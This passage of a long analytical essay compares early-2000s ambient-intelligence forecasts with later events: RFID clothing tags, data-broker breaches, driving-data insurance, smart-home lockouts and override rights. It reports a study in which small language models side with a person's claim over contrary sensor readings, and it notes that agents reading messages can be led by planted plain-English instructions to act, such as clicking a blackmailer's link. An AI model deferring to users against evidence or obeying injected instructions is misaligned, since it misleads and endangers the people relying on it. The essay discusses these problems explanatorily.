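| GLM-4-9B | 0% / 100% | 8% / 92% | 25% / 0% |
| Qwen3-35B | 0% / 99% | 37.5% / 62.5% | 52% / 10% |

When given raw numbers, the models almost always chose the answer that matched the person's account. The largest model did better than the others on the home log. On health readings, three of the four models agreed with the sensors more often than with the person, but Llama and GLM usually chose an answer that neither the sensors nor the person supported.

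To find out why, the researchers measured how much each source changed a model's internal state, and what proportion of that change could affect the choice among the four answers. The proportion was 0.03 to 0.08 for raw motion readings and 0.07 to 0.17 for the person's claim, compared with about 0.03 expected from a random change in two of the models. The readings therefore altered the model's state but had little effect on its decision. A tendency to flatter users can't fully explain this, because the version of Llama tested had not been trained to follow instructions or please people.

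The paper describes the models as trusting users over sensors, but it might be more accurate to say they could barely read the sensors. When two of the models received sensor data and no claim from a person, they were right only 29% to 41% of the time, and guessing would get 25%. The paper also tests a remedy that weakens the person's influence inside the model. It raised accuracy on motion readings from almost zero to between 22% and 27.5%, about the level of guessing, and made the models worse when there was no conflict.

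These were small, open models answering questions built from templates, so the percentages don't indicate how often a commercial assistant makes such mistakes. A well-designed product would also use separate software to turn motion readings into a word such as "walking" before passing it to the language model. Still, designers shouldn't assume that a model will use raw numbers pasted into a prompt.

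Sensor readings shouldn't always override what people say, either. People are usually the best judges of their own pain, tiredness or comfort, and Zhang and colleagues want designers to decide openly, for each use, which source should take priority. Mrs Klein's case shows why this is difficult. She was wrong about her condition, and a system that believed her would have left her on the bench, just as the paramedics did.

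### Filters and alarms in daily use

Evidence from daily life is scattered, and little of it measures how often an AI filter hides something its owner needed. An older experiment with a simpler method, published in 2019, is still helpful. Researchers changed how 237 people in India received phone notifications for two weeks. People who got them in three batches a day felt less stressed and more in control than those who got them as usual. People who got none were more anxious and worried more about missing something. Maruja would probably have been better off with a device that held her messages until after lunch, because that requires no judgement about what matters to her.

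Software that judges or rewrites messages can make worse mistakes than a timer can. In December 2024, some iPhone owners received a false AI summary from Apple, under the BBC's name, that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of an American insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple suspended its news summaries the next month.

Home assistants also misidentify what their cameras record. When a reviewer for *Ars Technica* tested Gemini for Home in late 2025, it reported a dog in the family room as a deer. A single mistake like this is minor, but repeated false alarms were the reason the Sebastianis' house no longer called the police. Emergency dispatchers in Colorado also dealt with false alarms in the winter of 2022–23, when iPhones and Apple Watches mistook skiers' falls for car crashes and called for help. The same feature has brought help to people in real crashes, so turning it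 off would have carried a risk too.

### What SWAMI did not foresee

SWAMI correctly predicted that connected homes would become targets, and it identified many of the weaknesses attackers would use, such as easy codes, cheap sensors and people in a hurry. In its stories, though, attackers use words to deceive people but need code to attack machines, so nobody can take over an assistant just by writing it a sentence. Maruja, for example, falls for an offer that expires in an hour, and spyware carries out the rest of the attack.

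There was already a precedent in 2005, when attackers were typing database commands into website forms and badly written programs were carrying them out. But programmers knew how to prevent this by keeping commands separate from data, and no household assistant yet existed that would obey a stranger's instructions in plain English. A newspaper search for similar events would have found nothing, so the reality check that made SWAMI's other threats convincing could not have suggested this one.

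Ahonen and colleagues advised consumers to be sceptical of special offers. That is still good advice, but people who let an agent read their messages now need the agent to be sceptical too. If Paul had used such an agent, it might have clicked on the blackmailer's link while he was still talking to his boss.

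## Tagged clothes and the data company

SWAMI made two forecasts about tracking. In the story of the Sebastiani family, burglars choose a victim by reading a radio tag in a blouse. In another story, employees of a company with files on almost everyone steal those files, and the company hides the theft. The burglary forecast was largely wrong about the method criminals would use, while the data theft forecast was largely right but underestimated how many people a single theft could affect.

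### The borrowed blouse

In a story by Ahonen and colleagues, Maruja Sebastiani is wearing a blouse that belongs to her friend Claire when she walks past a gang in a park. The gang reads the RFID tag in the blouse and learns which shop sold it. They break into the shop's customer database and find that the buyer is a well-off woman who lives alone in a rich part of the city. They assume the buyer is the woman in the park and go to burgle her flat. But Claire is at home, working. The burglars punch her in the face and leave with her wrist device, her wallet and some jewels.

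A clothing tag consists of a thin antenna and a chip that can be as small as 0.3 millimetres square. It has no battery. The antenna draws power for the chip from a reader's radio waves, and the chip responds with a number. Companies can use this number to look up information in their own databases, as Spiekermann explains in *User Control in Ubiquitous Computing*. The number identifies the individual item, whereas two identical blouses usually have the same barcode.

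A reader operating at legal power can pick up such a tag from two to five metres away, though some industry experts told Spiekermann six to eight. A thief who ignored the legal limit could read it from further away. The reader doesn't need a clear view of the tag, and the wearer notices nothing. Some other tags, such as those vets implant in pets, can be read only from within about 10 centimetres, according to RFID Journal's *RFID Surveillance Less Threat than Perception* (2022). The article adds that signals from clothing tags pass poorly through the body because it contains so much liquid. The gang could probably have read the tag in Maruja's blouse from a few metres away, but not from across the park.

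The next step, finding the buyer's address, is harder than it looks in the story. The number identifies the brand, but the gang can trace the blouse to a shop only if the brand runs its own shops or the gang can get into both the brand's and the shop's records. The shop must also have recorded which customer bought that particular blouse and where she lives.

### Benetton, Metro and the promise to disable tags

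In March 2003 Philips's chip-making division announced that Benetton would put RFID labels on all the clothes in its Sisley range. Katherine Albrecht, a Harvard doctoral student who led the campaign group CASPIAN, called for a boycott. "We would rather go naked than wear clothing tagged with spy chips," she said, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive. Within weeks Benetton said that its clothes contained no chips and that it was still studying the technology.

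RFID Journal's *Benetton Explains RFID Privacy Flap* (2003) casts doubt on the campaigners' apparent victory. Mauro Benetton, the company's marketing director and president of the firm running the tests, said that Philips had mistaken a trial for a decision. The company would tag the range only if the trial showed that it would pay, he said, and "we never stopped the test". He had wanted to leave the tags in after sale so that a washing machine could read them and choose the right programme, but he promised to remove them for customers who asked. The boycott wasn't the only reason for caution, because financial analysts were also questioning the cost.

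Metro, a German retail group, tagged cream cheese, shampoo and razor blades at a test shop in Rheinberg. In early 2004 Albrecht toured the shop with the German digital rights group FoeBuD, which then tested its loyalty card with a reader and found a tag inside. Neither the application form nor the signs in the shop mentioned the tag, according to an account FoeBuD archived. Only about 40 people came to the protest that followed, but Metro agreed to replace 10,000 cards. FoeBuD's *German revolt against RFID* calls this "an immediate success".

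Metro's explanation was fairly innocent. Blau (2004) reports in *Metro Store bows to pressure from anti-RFID activists* that the card let customers watch film trailers in the shop, and the tag let the system check that they were old enough. A barcode could do the same job. The more serious discovery was that the machine at the exit, which was supposed to deactivate the tags on products, erased the product code but left the chip's serial number. Someone with a reader could no longer tell that a shopper was carrying razor blades, but could still recognise the same chip, and so probably the same person, on another day. Metro promised that by the middle of the year it would have a machine that erased both numbers.

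By then the industry had begun to write its own rules. GS1, the body that manages barcodes, first published privacy guidelines in 2003 and formally adopted them in 2005, according to RFID Journal's *GS1 Updates Privacy Guidelines for EPC Technology* (2013). They promise customers clear notice that a product has a tag and information on how to "discard or remove or in the future disable" it. The words "in the future" weaken the promise considerably. GS1 explained that there was not yet an efficient, affordable and reliable way to disable tags, and it expected most tags to be on packaging that people would throw away.

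Customers seem to have wanted the simplest solution. Between 2004 and 2006, with funding from Metro, Spiekermann tested several privacy protections on more than 500 people. One protection locked each tag at the shop's exit and let the owner unlock it later with a password. More than 60% preferred that the shop permanently disable the tag, although they also saw benefits in tags that worked after the sale.

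The European Commission took nearly the same position in its *Commission Recommendation of 12 May 2009* (2009), which says that shops should remove or deactivate tags at the till, immediately and free of charge, unless the customer agrees to keep them working. Customers should also be able to check that the deactivation worked. But a large exception lets shops leave tags working if the company's own assessment concludes that they are unlikely to threaten privacy. The shop then only has to offer an easy and free way to remove or disable them. EDRi's *EU supports RFID with proper protection of consumers' privacy* (2009) points out that the recommendation was not binding.

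### Forty-two billion tags and no burglar

Data Collection Online (2009) gave a figure of 2.2 billion RFID tags when the Commission issued its recommendation. In 2025, four manufacturers alone shipped 42.7 billion chips for the long-range tags used on clothes, according to the RAIN Alliance, their trade association. That is about five for every person on Earth. The RAIN Alliance (2025) counted 52.8 billion for 2024, but that figure covered five manufacturers, so the apparent fall is partly due to the change in who reported.

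Despite all these tags, no burglary like Claire's seems to be on record. The closest well-studied fear is that thieves will read bank cards through people's pockets. UK Finance, the British banking association, confirmed for Digital Trends' *RFID-blocking products are practically worthless* that it had no verified report of anyone losing money this way. Bank cards have encryption that clothing tags lack, so this is only indirect evidence about clothes. It does suggest that thieves who can buy thousands of stolen card numbers online avoid methods that require standing close to each victim.

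Criminals have now carried out the second half of the gang's method, breaking into a database to choose a home. In October 2025 hackers entered the French Shooting Federation's systems through a compromised internal account. They took the names, addresses and telephone numbers of about a million current and former members, according to prosecutors cited in Particle.news' *France's Shooting Federation Hack Fuels Gun Thefts*. This gave thieves a list of homes likely to contain guns. Infosecurity Magazine describes a man near Paris who posed as a police officer to get into a member's home and steal firearms. Thieves in Nice used the same trick. By 7 November the official warning, Cybermalveillance.gouv.fr's *Sensibilisation aux appels et interventions de faux policiers, gendarmes ou douaniers* (2025), told members to expect such visits.

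Hackers also stole data from France's hunting federation in January 2026, according to The Connexion's *Gun owners' personal data hacked in cyberattack of French government site*. A membership list is more useful to burglars than a tagged blouse, because the list covers a whole country and the person wearing the blouse may have borrowed it.

### Was the fear mistaken?

The protests led Metro to drop its tagged cards and the industry to adopt guidelines that mention disposal, removal and notice. It is much less clear that they prevented any burglaries. RFID Journal's *What Do I Need to Know When Deploying a Retail RFID System?* explains that shops usually leave the tag working but put it on a label that the customer throws away. This protects privacy well, but it also suits the shop, because paper labels are cheap and staff can use a working tag, but not a disabled one, to process returns.

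There was also a technical reason. Ordinary fabric tags may survive a couple of washes but not fifty, according to *The Case for Washable RFID Tags* (RFID Journal, 2024), an article by an executive at a tag manufacturer. Shops mostly wanted to count their stock, so they had little reason to pay for a tag that would last as long as the garment.

The United States has no national equivalent of the Commission's recommendation, yet tagged clothes don't seem to have led to burglaries there either, so the recommendation was probably not decisive. This comparison can't show what the protests achieved, because American companies faced the same campaigners and followed the same guidelines.

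The fear of burglary was exaggerated, but the campaigners' broader objection to permanent, readable tags was reasonable, and it may soon matter more. Manufacturers now want tags that stay in clothes for life, to catch fraudulent returns and help recycling plants sort fabrics. RFID Journal reports that Sensormatic, a supplier of anti-theft systems, has introduced sewn-in tags. The European Union's planned "digital product passport", a record of what a product is made of and how to recycle it, could use such tags, although most passports so far use a printed code. Reading long-range tags required special equipment until recently, but phone chip suppliers are now adding the ability to their products.

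These plans have already led to another exaggerated fear. RMIT's *New digital clothing tags cannot track or control you* examines a 2023 video claiming that digital clothing labels were a way to dictate people's behaviour. A tag can't do that, and a stranger who reads one still gets only a number. But a sewn-in tag that many phones can read would remove two of the gang's practical difficulties. The Commission's original rule, that a shop should disable a tag unless the customer wants it, would then be more useful than it was in 2009.

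### Phones and Bluetooth trackers

A phone is better than a clothing tag for following someone, because it has its own power, determines its own location and is nearly always with its owner. Many apps have passed these locations to advertisers and data brokers, with an identification number instead of a name. In 2019 *The New York Times* examined a file with more than 50 billion locations from the phones of over 12 million Americans. Reporters could identify many of the owners, because two people rarely share both a nighttime and a daytime address.

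Such data has harmed some of the people in it. In 2021 a senior American priest resigned after a Catholic news site used commercially available data to link his phone to a gay dating app and to gay bars. In January 2025 hackers claimed to have stolen location data from the broker Gravy Analytics, and published a sample with tens of millions of locations.

Bluetooth trackers come closest to what SWAMI imagined. Apple's AirTag, a disc about the size of a large coin, went on sale in April 2021 for $29 to help people find their keys and bags. It broadcasts a short-range signal, and any nearby iPhone sends the tag's encrypted location to Apple, where the owner can look it up. The gang in the park had to bring a reader to the tag, but an AirTag uses hundreds of millions of strangers' phones as readers, so a stalker can follow a car across a country without leaving home.

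Crimes involving AirTags are well documented. In 2022 the technology site Motherboard obtained eight months of records from eight American police departments. It found 150 reports that mentioned AirTags, and in 50 of them women had received phone alerts that someone else's AirTag was tracking them. The same year, a woman in Indianapolis used an AirTag to find her boyfriend at a bar, then ran him over and killed him.

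Most of those women learned about the tracker because Apple had built in a warning that clothing tags never had. At first it appeared automatically only on iPhones. Apple and Google then agreed on a common standard, and since May 2024 Android phones have also been able to warn their owners about unknown trackers of several makes. The warning takes time to appear, and a stalker can remove the loudspeaker meant to help people find the tracker. The warning can also alert a thief to a tracker in a stolen bag. It is still a better safeguard than a notice on a price label, because it reaches the person at risk while they are being tracked.

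### The Data Mining Corporation

SWAMI set its other story around 2018. In it, the Data Mining Corporation (DMC) buys personal data from hundreds of sources, including insurers, shops, phone companies and police forces, and sells the combined profiles back to many of them. It has avoided legal limits on transferring data by merging with companies that own large databases. Ahonen and colleagues describe its aim as a global monopoly.

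Three employees in DMC's London office each have access to part of the data, and together they can reach nearly all of it. One night they make an extra back-up and carry it out on a device the size of a pack of cards. DMC requires its staff to have location implants and reserves the right to check the sensors in their homes, but the thieves have disabled their implants and flown to Costa Rica. The head of public relations wants to hide the theft to protect the share price and a planned listing in Tokyo. After a wave of identity fraud and blackmail, a newspaper traces the cause to DMC, which has lost data on about 16 million people in Britain and the United States. Customers sue, but the American government rescues the company because its own security agencies depend on it.

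Data brokers were already in the news when SWAMI began work. In February 2005 ChoicePoint, an American broker, admitted that it had sold records on about 145,000 people to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. SWAMI went further by considering what would happen if such a company became much larger. Two real cases can be compared fairly closely with the one it imagined.

| | DMC | Equifax | National Public Data |
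|---|---|---|---|
| Year | About 2018 | 2017 | 2024 |
| Business | Profiles for companies and governments | Credit records | Background checks |
| People affected | About 16 million | About 147 million | 1.3 million by its own report, probably far more |
| Thieves | Three employees | Chinese military hackers, according to an American indictment | Outside hackers |
| Disclosure | After a newspaper exposed it | About six weeks after discovery | Months after the data was on sale |
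| Consequence for the company | Government rescue | Settlement of up to $700 million | Bankruptcy |

Equifax had a similar business model to DMC, since lenders supply much of its data and also buy its reports. The theft of its data affected about nine times as many people. The hackers got in through a flaw in a web program that Equifax had left unfixed for two months after a correction was available, and they went undetected for 76 days. In the story, DMC's president leaves with $100 million, and *Fortune* estimated that Equifax's chief executive would leave with as much as $90 million in pay, shares and pension.

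DMC's customers find purchases they never made on their monthly statements, but investigators haven't publicly linked the Equifax data to a comparable wave of fraud. If the hackers did work for the Chinese military, they probably wanted the data for espionage. The number of people whose data is stolen is therefore a poor measure of how many are harmed.

National Public Data is the more worrying case because it was so small. Its owner ran it from a home office in Florida, DMC's home state. In April 2024 a hacker offered its files for sale, claiming they held 2.9 billion records. The company told the authorities in Maine that 1.3 million people were affected, but the privacy firm Atlas found about 272 million different Social Security numbers in the leaked files, many belonging to people who had died. The security researcher Troy Hunt found his email address in the files beside names and birth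 dates that weren't his. DMC's lawyers similarly admit in court that its profiles are never fully reliable.

SWAMI warned that one company could become too large for governments to let fail. But storage became cheap enough for a very small company to also hold data on most American adults, and such a company has little money for security or for compensating victims.

### Insiders, secrecy and rescue

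Other companies have lost data to employees, though Equifax and National Public Data did not. In 2014 South Korean prosecutors announced that a worker from the Korea Credit Bureau, a credit-rating company, had copied the details of about 20 million card customers onto a portable drive. In November 2025 Coupang, the country's largest online retailer, disclosed a theft of data from 33.7 million accounts, and suspicion fell on a former employee. SWAMI had a good point that strong outer defences do little against people who already have access.

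The most dangerous insider case resembles both of SWAMI's stories. Criminals bribed overseas customer-support workers at Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, to copy data on nearly 70,000 customers. It included home addresses and account balances, according to The Star's *Crypto high-rollers go big on bodyguards to deter kidnappers* (2025). A thief with both can see who is rich and where they live, which is what the gang wanted to learn from Claire's blouse. Coinbase disclosed the theft days after attackers in France tried to kidnap the daughter and grandson of a cryptocurrency executive. Those attackers didn't need the Coinbase data, but bodyguards' clients feared that others would use it.

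Uber's handling of a 2016 data breach most closely matches DMC's secrecy. Hackers took data on 57 million of Uber's customers and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, had them sign confidentiality agreements and said nothing publicly for a year. In 2022 an American jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing an investigation and concealing a crime.

No government appears to have rescued a data broker. The closest Equifax came was a $7.25 million contract to verify taxpayers' identities, which the American tax authority gave it weeks after it disclosed its breach. The agency thought the service couldn't be interrupted, but suspended the contract after an outcry. Governments have since stepped in after attacks on other kinds of company. In 2024, after hackers disabled Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments, the US government advanced more than $3 billion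 to hospitals and doctors who depended on it. The attack also exposed data on about 190 million people. In 2025 the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to Jaguar Land Rover after a cyberattack stopped its factories. SWAMI was right that dependence on one company can force a government to act, but wrong about which companies would be indispensable.

The weakest assumption in SWAMI's story is that tracking would depend on expensive infrastructure, which poorer countries would lack. DMC can't trace its employees in Costa Rica because the country has no network of sensors, and immigration officers complain that they lack data on travellers from such places. But phones spread to poorer countries without that infrastructure, and brokers can collect data from a phone in San José as easily as from one in London.

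### Insurance priced from driving data

Bohn and colleagues imagined a more routine use of personal data, in which a car reports to its owner's insurer. Insurers usually set prices by broad categories such as age and address, because they can't see how each customer behaves. With such a car, a careful driver would no longer pay extra because the insurer couldn't tell how they drove. At the extreme, an "insurance meter" on the dashboard would show the price changing with the road, the weather and the person's driving. Health insurance might work similarly, with a higher price after a cigarette and a lower one after a walk in the park.

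Bohn and colleagues also explained why a right to refuse might not protect people for long. The safest drivers gain most from sharing their data, so they share it first. The drivers who still refuse are riskier on average, so their premiums rise. The next-safest drivers then have a reason to share, which raises premiums again for the rest. Poorer drivers would find it hardest to pay for their privacy. Bohn and colleagues considered a remedy in which the car encrypts its records and the customer releases the key only after an accident. They doubted that insurers would accept it, since encrypted data is of little use for setting prices.

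Within a few years, insurers began to offer discounts for monitored driving. Economists Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied one such programme at a large American insurer and found that drivers became about 30% safer while the insurer monitored them. These customers had chosen to be monitored.

Many General Motors customers had not knowingly made that choice. In March 2024 *The New York Times* described a driver near Seattle whose premium had risen by 21%. He asked the data broker LexisNexis for his file and received a record of 640 trips he and his wife had taken in their Chevrolet over six months. It listed each trip's start and end times, distance, and any speeding, hard braking or sharp acceleration. The data had come from General Motors, which promoted its "Smart Driver" feature as a way to improve one's driving but also used it to supply data to brokers who sold it to insurers.

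General Motors stopped these sales within weeks. In January 2025 the FTC accused it of using a misleading sign-up process and of selling data without proper consent, including locations recorded as often as every three seconds. The settlement, which the FTC finalized in January 2026, did not include a fine. It bars General Motors for five years from giving location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies, the kind of broker that supplies insurers. For 20 years the company must get clear consent before it collects, uses or shares data from connected cars, with a few exceptions such as emergencies. Drivers can obtain and delete their data, and can turn off precise location tracking if their car has the technology for it.

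The ban on sales to brokers is stronger than most privacy settlements, but it covers one manufacturer and part of it expires in 2031. Two American senators reported in 2024 that Honda had earned only 26 cents per car from a similar arrangement and Hyundai 61 cents. A driver could lose hundreds of dollars a year through a sale that earned the manufacturer less than a dollar, which makes it hard to accept the usual argument that customers get cheaper products in return for their data.

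Bohn and colleagues predicted the incentive correctly but expected the monitoring to be more visible. A driver with an insurance meter could slow down when the price rose, but the driver near Seattle learned of the monitoring only after his premium had gone up.

### What agents' conversations and memories add

A data broker has to infer what people think from what they buy and where they go, whereas people tell an AI system directly about their symptoms, quarrels and debts, often in more detail than they would give a friend. An agent with a lasting memory also stores what it has inferred about them and, in many cases, has access to their accounts.

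Several leaks in 2025 and 2026 show how poorly some companies protect such records. In August 2025 *Forbes* reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok, because clicking "share" created a public web page. In January 2026 a researcher found that a misconfigured database gave access to about 300 million messages from 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that resells access to other companies' models. That month two other researchers discovered that anyone with a Google account could read some 50,000 conversations between children and talking toys made by a company called Bondu. The companies fixed the last two problems, and there is no public evidence that criminals had exploited them before the researchers found them.

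Data brokers have also begun to collect people's conversations with AI assistants. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that browser extensions with more than eight million users were copying everything people typed into ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants, along with the replies. The most popular was a free VPN, which people install to protect their privacy. According to its privacy policy, it shared such data with an affiliated broker for marketing analysis. A company like DMC, which bought data from hundreds of sources, would find few as revealing as these conversations.

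Agents create an additional danger because someone who steals the keys they store may be able to send messages from the owner's accounts straight away, whereas someone who steals a file from Equifax still has to persuade a bank that they are the person in it. In February 2026 another security firm, Hudson Rock, described malicious software that had copied an OpenClaw agent's files from its owner's computer, including an access token, cryptographic keys and the agent's instructions and notes on its owner. The software took any files that seemed valuable and wasn't targeting OpenClaw specifically. The case involved one victim, so it doesn't show how common such thefts are.

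Keeping an agent's memory at home would prevent a single theft from exposing millions of people, but it would make each owner responsible for security and back-ups. Claire didn't want her profile online, so she kept the only back-up on her home computer. The burglars destroyed the computer and took the wrist device, and she had to train a new one from scratch.

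## The off-switch and the last word

The experts behind the ISTAG scenarios thought people would accept ambient intelligence only if they could control it. Ducatel and colleagues wrote that the off-switch should be "within reach", because the technology could easily start to feel like "them controlling us". The experts also kept asking for a sort of volume control that would let people set different levels of access for different purposes and times.

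Neither control appears in the scenario about Carmen, the commuter with the shopping list. On her way home, pollution passes a threshold and the city lowers the maximum speed of every motor vehicle, including the shared car she is in. The scenario doesn't mention any way for the driver to refuse. Perhaps nobody should be able to, since everyone in the city breathes the same air. Still, the report called for ordinary people to be in control, and the driver in this scenario apparently is not.

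### Control by giving it away

Switches also become less useful as devices multiply. In *Proactive Computing*, Tennenhouse (2000) estimated that the world would install at least eight billion processors that year, only about 150 million of them in laptops, desktops and servers. Most of the others would be inside vehicles, appliances and machines. If each person had hundreds or thousands of networked computers, nobody could keep track of them all. Some would also have to react faster than a person can, as anti-lock brakes already did.

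Tennenhouse therefore wanted people to stop supervising each device and move from "in the loop", where a computer waits for their commands, to "above the loop", where they set policy and oversee the whole system. He expected software agents to multiply even faster than devices, perhaps to millions per person, and wanted researchers to find ways for people to stay in control while the agents negotiated with one another. He suggested, among other things, a control system that guarantees only that a machine stays within broad limits known to be safe, and leaves the details to less predictable software.

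The argument is convincing about effort, but it assumes a supervisor can tell when to step in. Tennenhouse himself noted that some remotely supervised vehicles needed more human attention than vehicles with a driver inside.

Brey called the idea a paradox, because people were supposed to gain control by giving it away. He accepted that this could work. A stereo that responds to a snap of the fingers is easier to control than one with a row of buttons, and a machine that takes over a tedious task leaves its owner free for something better. But he also described four ways in which people could lose control:

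- The object guesses wrongly and does something its user doesn't want.
- The object tells people how to act, or makes them negotiate with it to get their own way.
- The object serves someone else's interests as well, such as a seller's.
- Other people use the object to watch its user, and then use what they learn against that person.

The second is the least obvious, because it can happen even when the object eventually does what its user wants. Correcting a machine takes effort, and people may feel uneasy about contradicting one that supposedly understands them. Brey quotes the writer Milon Gupta, who was relieved that the computer and heating system at home were dumb, and feared that physically unobtrusive devices would turn out to be "psychologically obtrusive".

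Brey then argues that better software would not solve the problem. A machine that guesses badly will often act against its user's wishes, and he thinks bad guesses are likely because people can't predict what they will want in every situation. A machine that guesses almost perfectly may reason in ways too complicated for it to explain. It might conclude that its user wants to hear a 1920s jazz tune at high volume, or to order two hundred bottles of Chardonnay. The user must then distrust either the machine or their own judgement, and Brey thinks they lose control either way.

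Brey's argument about systems that guess well is weaker than his argument about systems that guess badly. People who can't follow a machine's reasoning can still see what it proposes to do, and can turn down an order for two hundred bottles of wine without understanding the algorithm behind it. Brey says that a well-designed system would have to guess accurately, keep outsiders from influencing it, and let users easily correct what it does. He gives reasons to doubt that designers will achieve the first two, but says little against the third. His argument is stronger for decisions whose results take years to appear, such as the choice of a pension plan, because the user then has little except the reasoning to check.

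### Technology paternalism

Rogers asked how designers should decide which activities to leave to people and which to hand over to machines, and Sarah Spiekermann and Frank Pallas proposed an answer. *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces* (Kinder, Ball and Busby, 2007) reports that they define technology paternalism as a machine acting on its own when its owner can't overrule it. A machine applies its rule every time, whereas a parent or an official who restricts people for their own good can at least listen to an excuse.

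Nova's *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions* recounts the example of a car that beeps when someone hasn't fastened a seat belt. This is a mild case, since the car still drives. Brey's *Ethical Aspects of Behavior Steering Technology* (2006) describes a stricter, short-lived US federal rule from the mid-1970s, under which a car would not start until someone had fastened the belt on every seat where its sensors detected weight. The sensors couldn't distinguish a passenger from a heavy parcel, and the mechanism often failed. Some drivers buckled the belts and stuffed them under the seats, and many had the mechanism illegally removed. In 1974 Congress abolished the requirement and limited the warning buzzer to eight seconds.

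The drivers had good reason to complain, and a mechanism that didn't mistake a parcel for a passenger might have lasted. But their victory probably did harm. No American state required adults to wear seat belts until New York did in 1984, and in the meantime many people died who would have survived with a belt on.

Spiekermann and Pallas wanted people to have a general right to the last word, so that they could overrule a machine's decision, with exceptions made only after very careful thought. According to Kinder and colleagues, Spiekermann and Pallas would let a machine block an action only if the action harmed others, as pollution does. Someone who drills without safety glasses risks only their own eyes, so the drill should still work. By this test, Carmen's city may slow her car. Brey would also ask whether elected representatives had approved the measure and whether gentler measures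 had failed.

The right to the last word conflicts with Weiser's hope that people would stop noticing computers, because control requires attention. "If machines are controlled, then they are not calm any more," Spiekermann and Pallas wrote in a passage that Nova quotes. Nova adds that automatic systems handle unusual events badly. A system might call the emergency services because a grandmother hasn't opened her refrigerator for two weeks, when she has gone to stay with her grandson.

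### Road crews in Britain

Kinder and colleagues examined the concept during two years of fieldwork at a large British company that builds and repairs roads. They interviewed managers and workers, rode in vans and watched crews at work. They soon found a problem with the example of the drill. An injured worker can sue the employer, so the worker's risk is also the company's, and a strict rule about safety glasses partly protects the company.

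At one depot, about ten inspectors recorded potholes on handheld computers. Managers planned to add a button that inspectors would have to press at each defect to save its satellite position. One inspector objected that he sometimes noted defects while driving past, since stopping on a three-lane roundabout was dangerous. He also liked to enter data in a café, where he could read the screen. Managers replied that exact positions would also improve safety, because repair crews would finish sooner and spend less time in traffic. The system was accurate only to within ten metres, so a crew might still not know which pothole to fill.

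The company had already put satellite trackers in the lorries that spread grit on icy roads. It told drivers the trackers would prove to clients what work they had done, then used the data to discipline some of them for speeding. Later the data cleared a driver who had been in an accident, and many of his colleagues began to think better of the system. An employee in a control room told the researchers that the tracking "protects the guys as well". But the crew of a van fitted with a camera said they disliked it and believed the company had installed it to watch them.

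Kinder and colleagues conclude that managers and workers struggle over such technology, and that workers sometimes benefit. Their evidence supports this, although it comes from one company. It is a less direct test of technology paternalism, because the button and the trackers only recorded what people did. The trackers did not stop lorries from speeding, and drivers could argue with the manager who read the data.

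### Do people want the last word?

Spiekermann tested the question more directly, with products that did not yet exist. In an online survey in November 2005, 3,675 people rated a refrigerator that orders food, a desk that operates a camera during calls, a car that books its own servicing and, in a scenario set in 2015, a compulsory speed system. Roughly half read that the machine acted and then informed its user. The others read that it made a suggestion and the user decided. For example, the speed system either slowed the car or advised the driver to brake.

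People noticed the difference, but it hardly changed their willingness to use the products. Spiekermann measured the effects as correlations, where 0 means no effect and 0.1 is the threshold for a small one. For the speed system, having the last word had an effect of 0.27 on people's sense of control but only 0.06 on their willingness to use it. For the other products, the effect on willingness was between 0.03 and 0.09. Another 200 people, chosen to resemble the German population more closely, filled in the survey on paper. They reported no significant difference in control over the refrigerator or the desk.

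A later survey of 266 people appears to contradict this. Spiekermann found that people who felt in control of a product liked it considerably more, and that this feeling mattered even more when they considered buying the refrigerator. The two results are compatible if changing who has the last word only slightly changes how much control most people feel they have. Both surveys also asked people to imagine a product that worked, and people would probably value an override much more after their refrigerator had ordered the wrong food.

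### Cars that slow down and thermostats that lock

Europe now has a real version of the speed system. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which uses a camera, a map or both to work out the speed limit. If the car exceeds the limit, the system warns the driver by sound or vibration, pushes back on the accelerator pedal, or gently slows the car. The driver can override it by pressing harder on the pedal, or turn it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

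Spiekermann and Pallas's exception would have allowed a stricter system, because speeding endangers other people. The strongest reason for the override is that these systems make mistakes. A camera may read a sign meant for a slip road, and without an override, the car could brake suddenly on a motorway. The disadvantage is that the drivers who most need the system can turn it off. Virginia has tried to deal with such drivers separately. Since July 2026, its courts have been able to order speed limiters for some people convicted of reckless driving, which removes the override only for people who have already put others at risk.

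On 30 August 2022, during a hot spell in Colorado, the utility Xcel Energy raised the settings on about 22,000 customers' thermostats and locked them for several hours. Some customers reported indoor temperatures of up to 88°F (31°C). The affected customers had joined a voluntary programme that paid $100 at the start and $25 a year for letting Xcel adjust their air conditioning on hot days. Normally they could cancel an adjustment. Xcel said this was the first time in the programme's six years that they could not, and that it had acted because of an unexpected equipment failure and heavy demand.

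Xcel had a fair argument, since a blackout would have left far more people without cooling. Customers had also agreed to the terms, though after six years of a working override they had come to expect one. The lock applied equally to a healthy adult and a sick baby. A better design would have capped the indoor temperature or let people opt out for medical reasons, with a plain warning at sign-up that they might lose the override in an emergency.

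### When the maker has the switch

ISTAG's experts worried that people would be unable to turn devices off. Often, manufacturers have instead turned off devices that their owners wanted to keep using. In May 2016 Nest, owned by Google's parent company, shut down the servers behind Revolv, a $299 hub for controlling lights and other appliances, and the hubs stopped working. In 2017 the maker of Garadget, an internet-connected garage door opener, cut off a customer who had left an angry review. He later said he had wanted to distance himself from the customer, and he restored the connection.

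In May 2023 Amazon locked a customer named Brandon Jackson out of his account, and so out of much of his smart home, for about a week. A delivery driver believed he had heard a racist insult from Jackson's doorbell. Jackson's cameras showed that nobody had been at home and that the doorbell had automatically asked, "Excuse me, can I help you?" Jackson could still operate his lights because he had set up other ways to control them, which many customers would not have done.

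Some shutdowns are accidental. When Amazon's data centres failed in October 2025, some owners of Eight Sleep beds, which heat, cool and tilt, could no longer adjust them. The company soon released an update that let people control the bed over Bluetooth. Google handled a planned shutdown better that month. It ended app control for its oldest Nest thermostats, but people could still turn the dial on the wall. Local control of basic functions would have helped in all these cases, and it is the closest thing in an ordinary home to the off-switch ISTAG wanted.

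### Controls for an AI agent

An AI agent can take hundreds of actions a day through its owner's accounts, so its owner faces much the same problem Tennenhouse described. Most of the controls are in the software around the language model. The model can send an email only by writing a request that specifies the message and address, which ordinary software then carries out. That software can also hold, refuse or record the request.

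| Control | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
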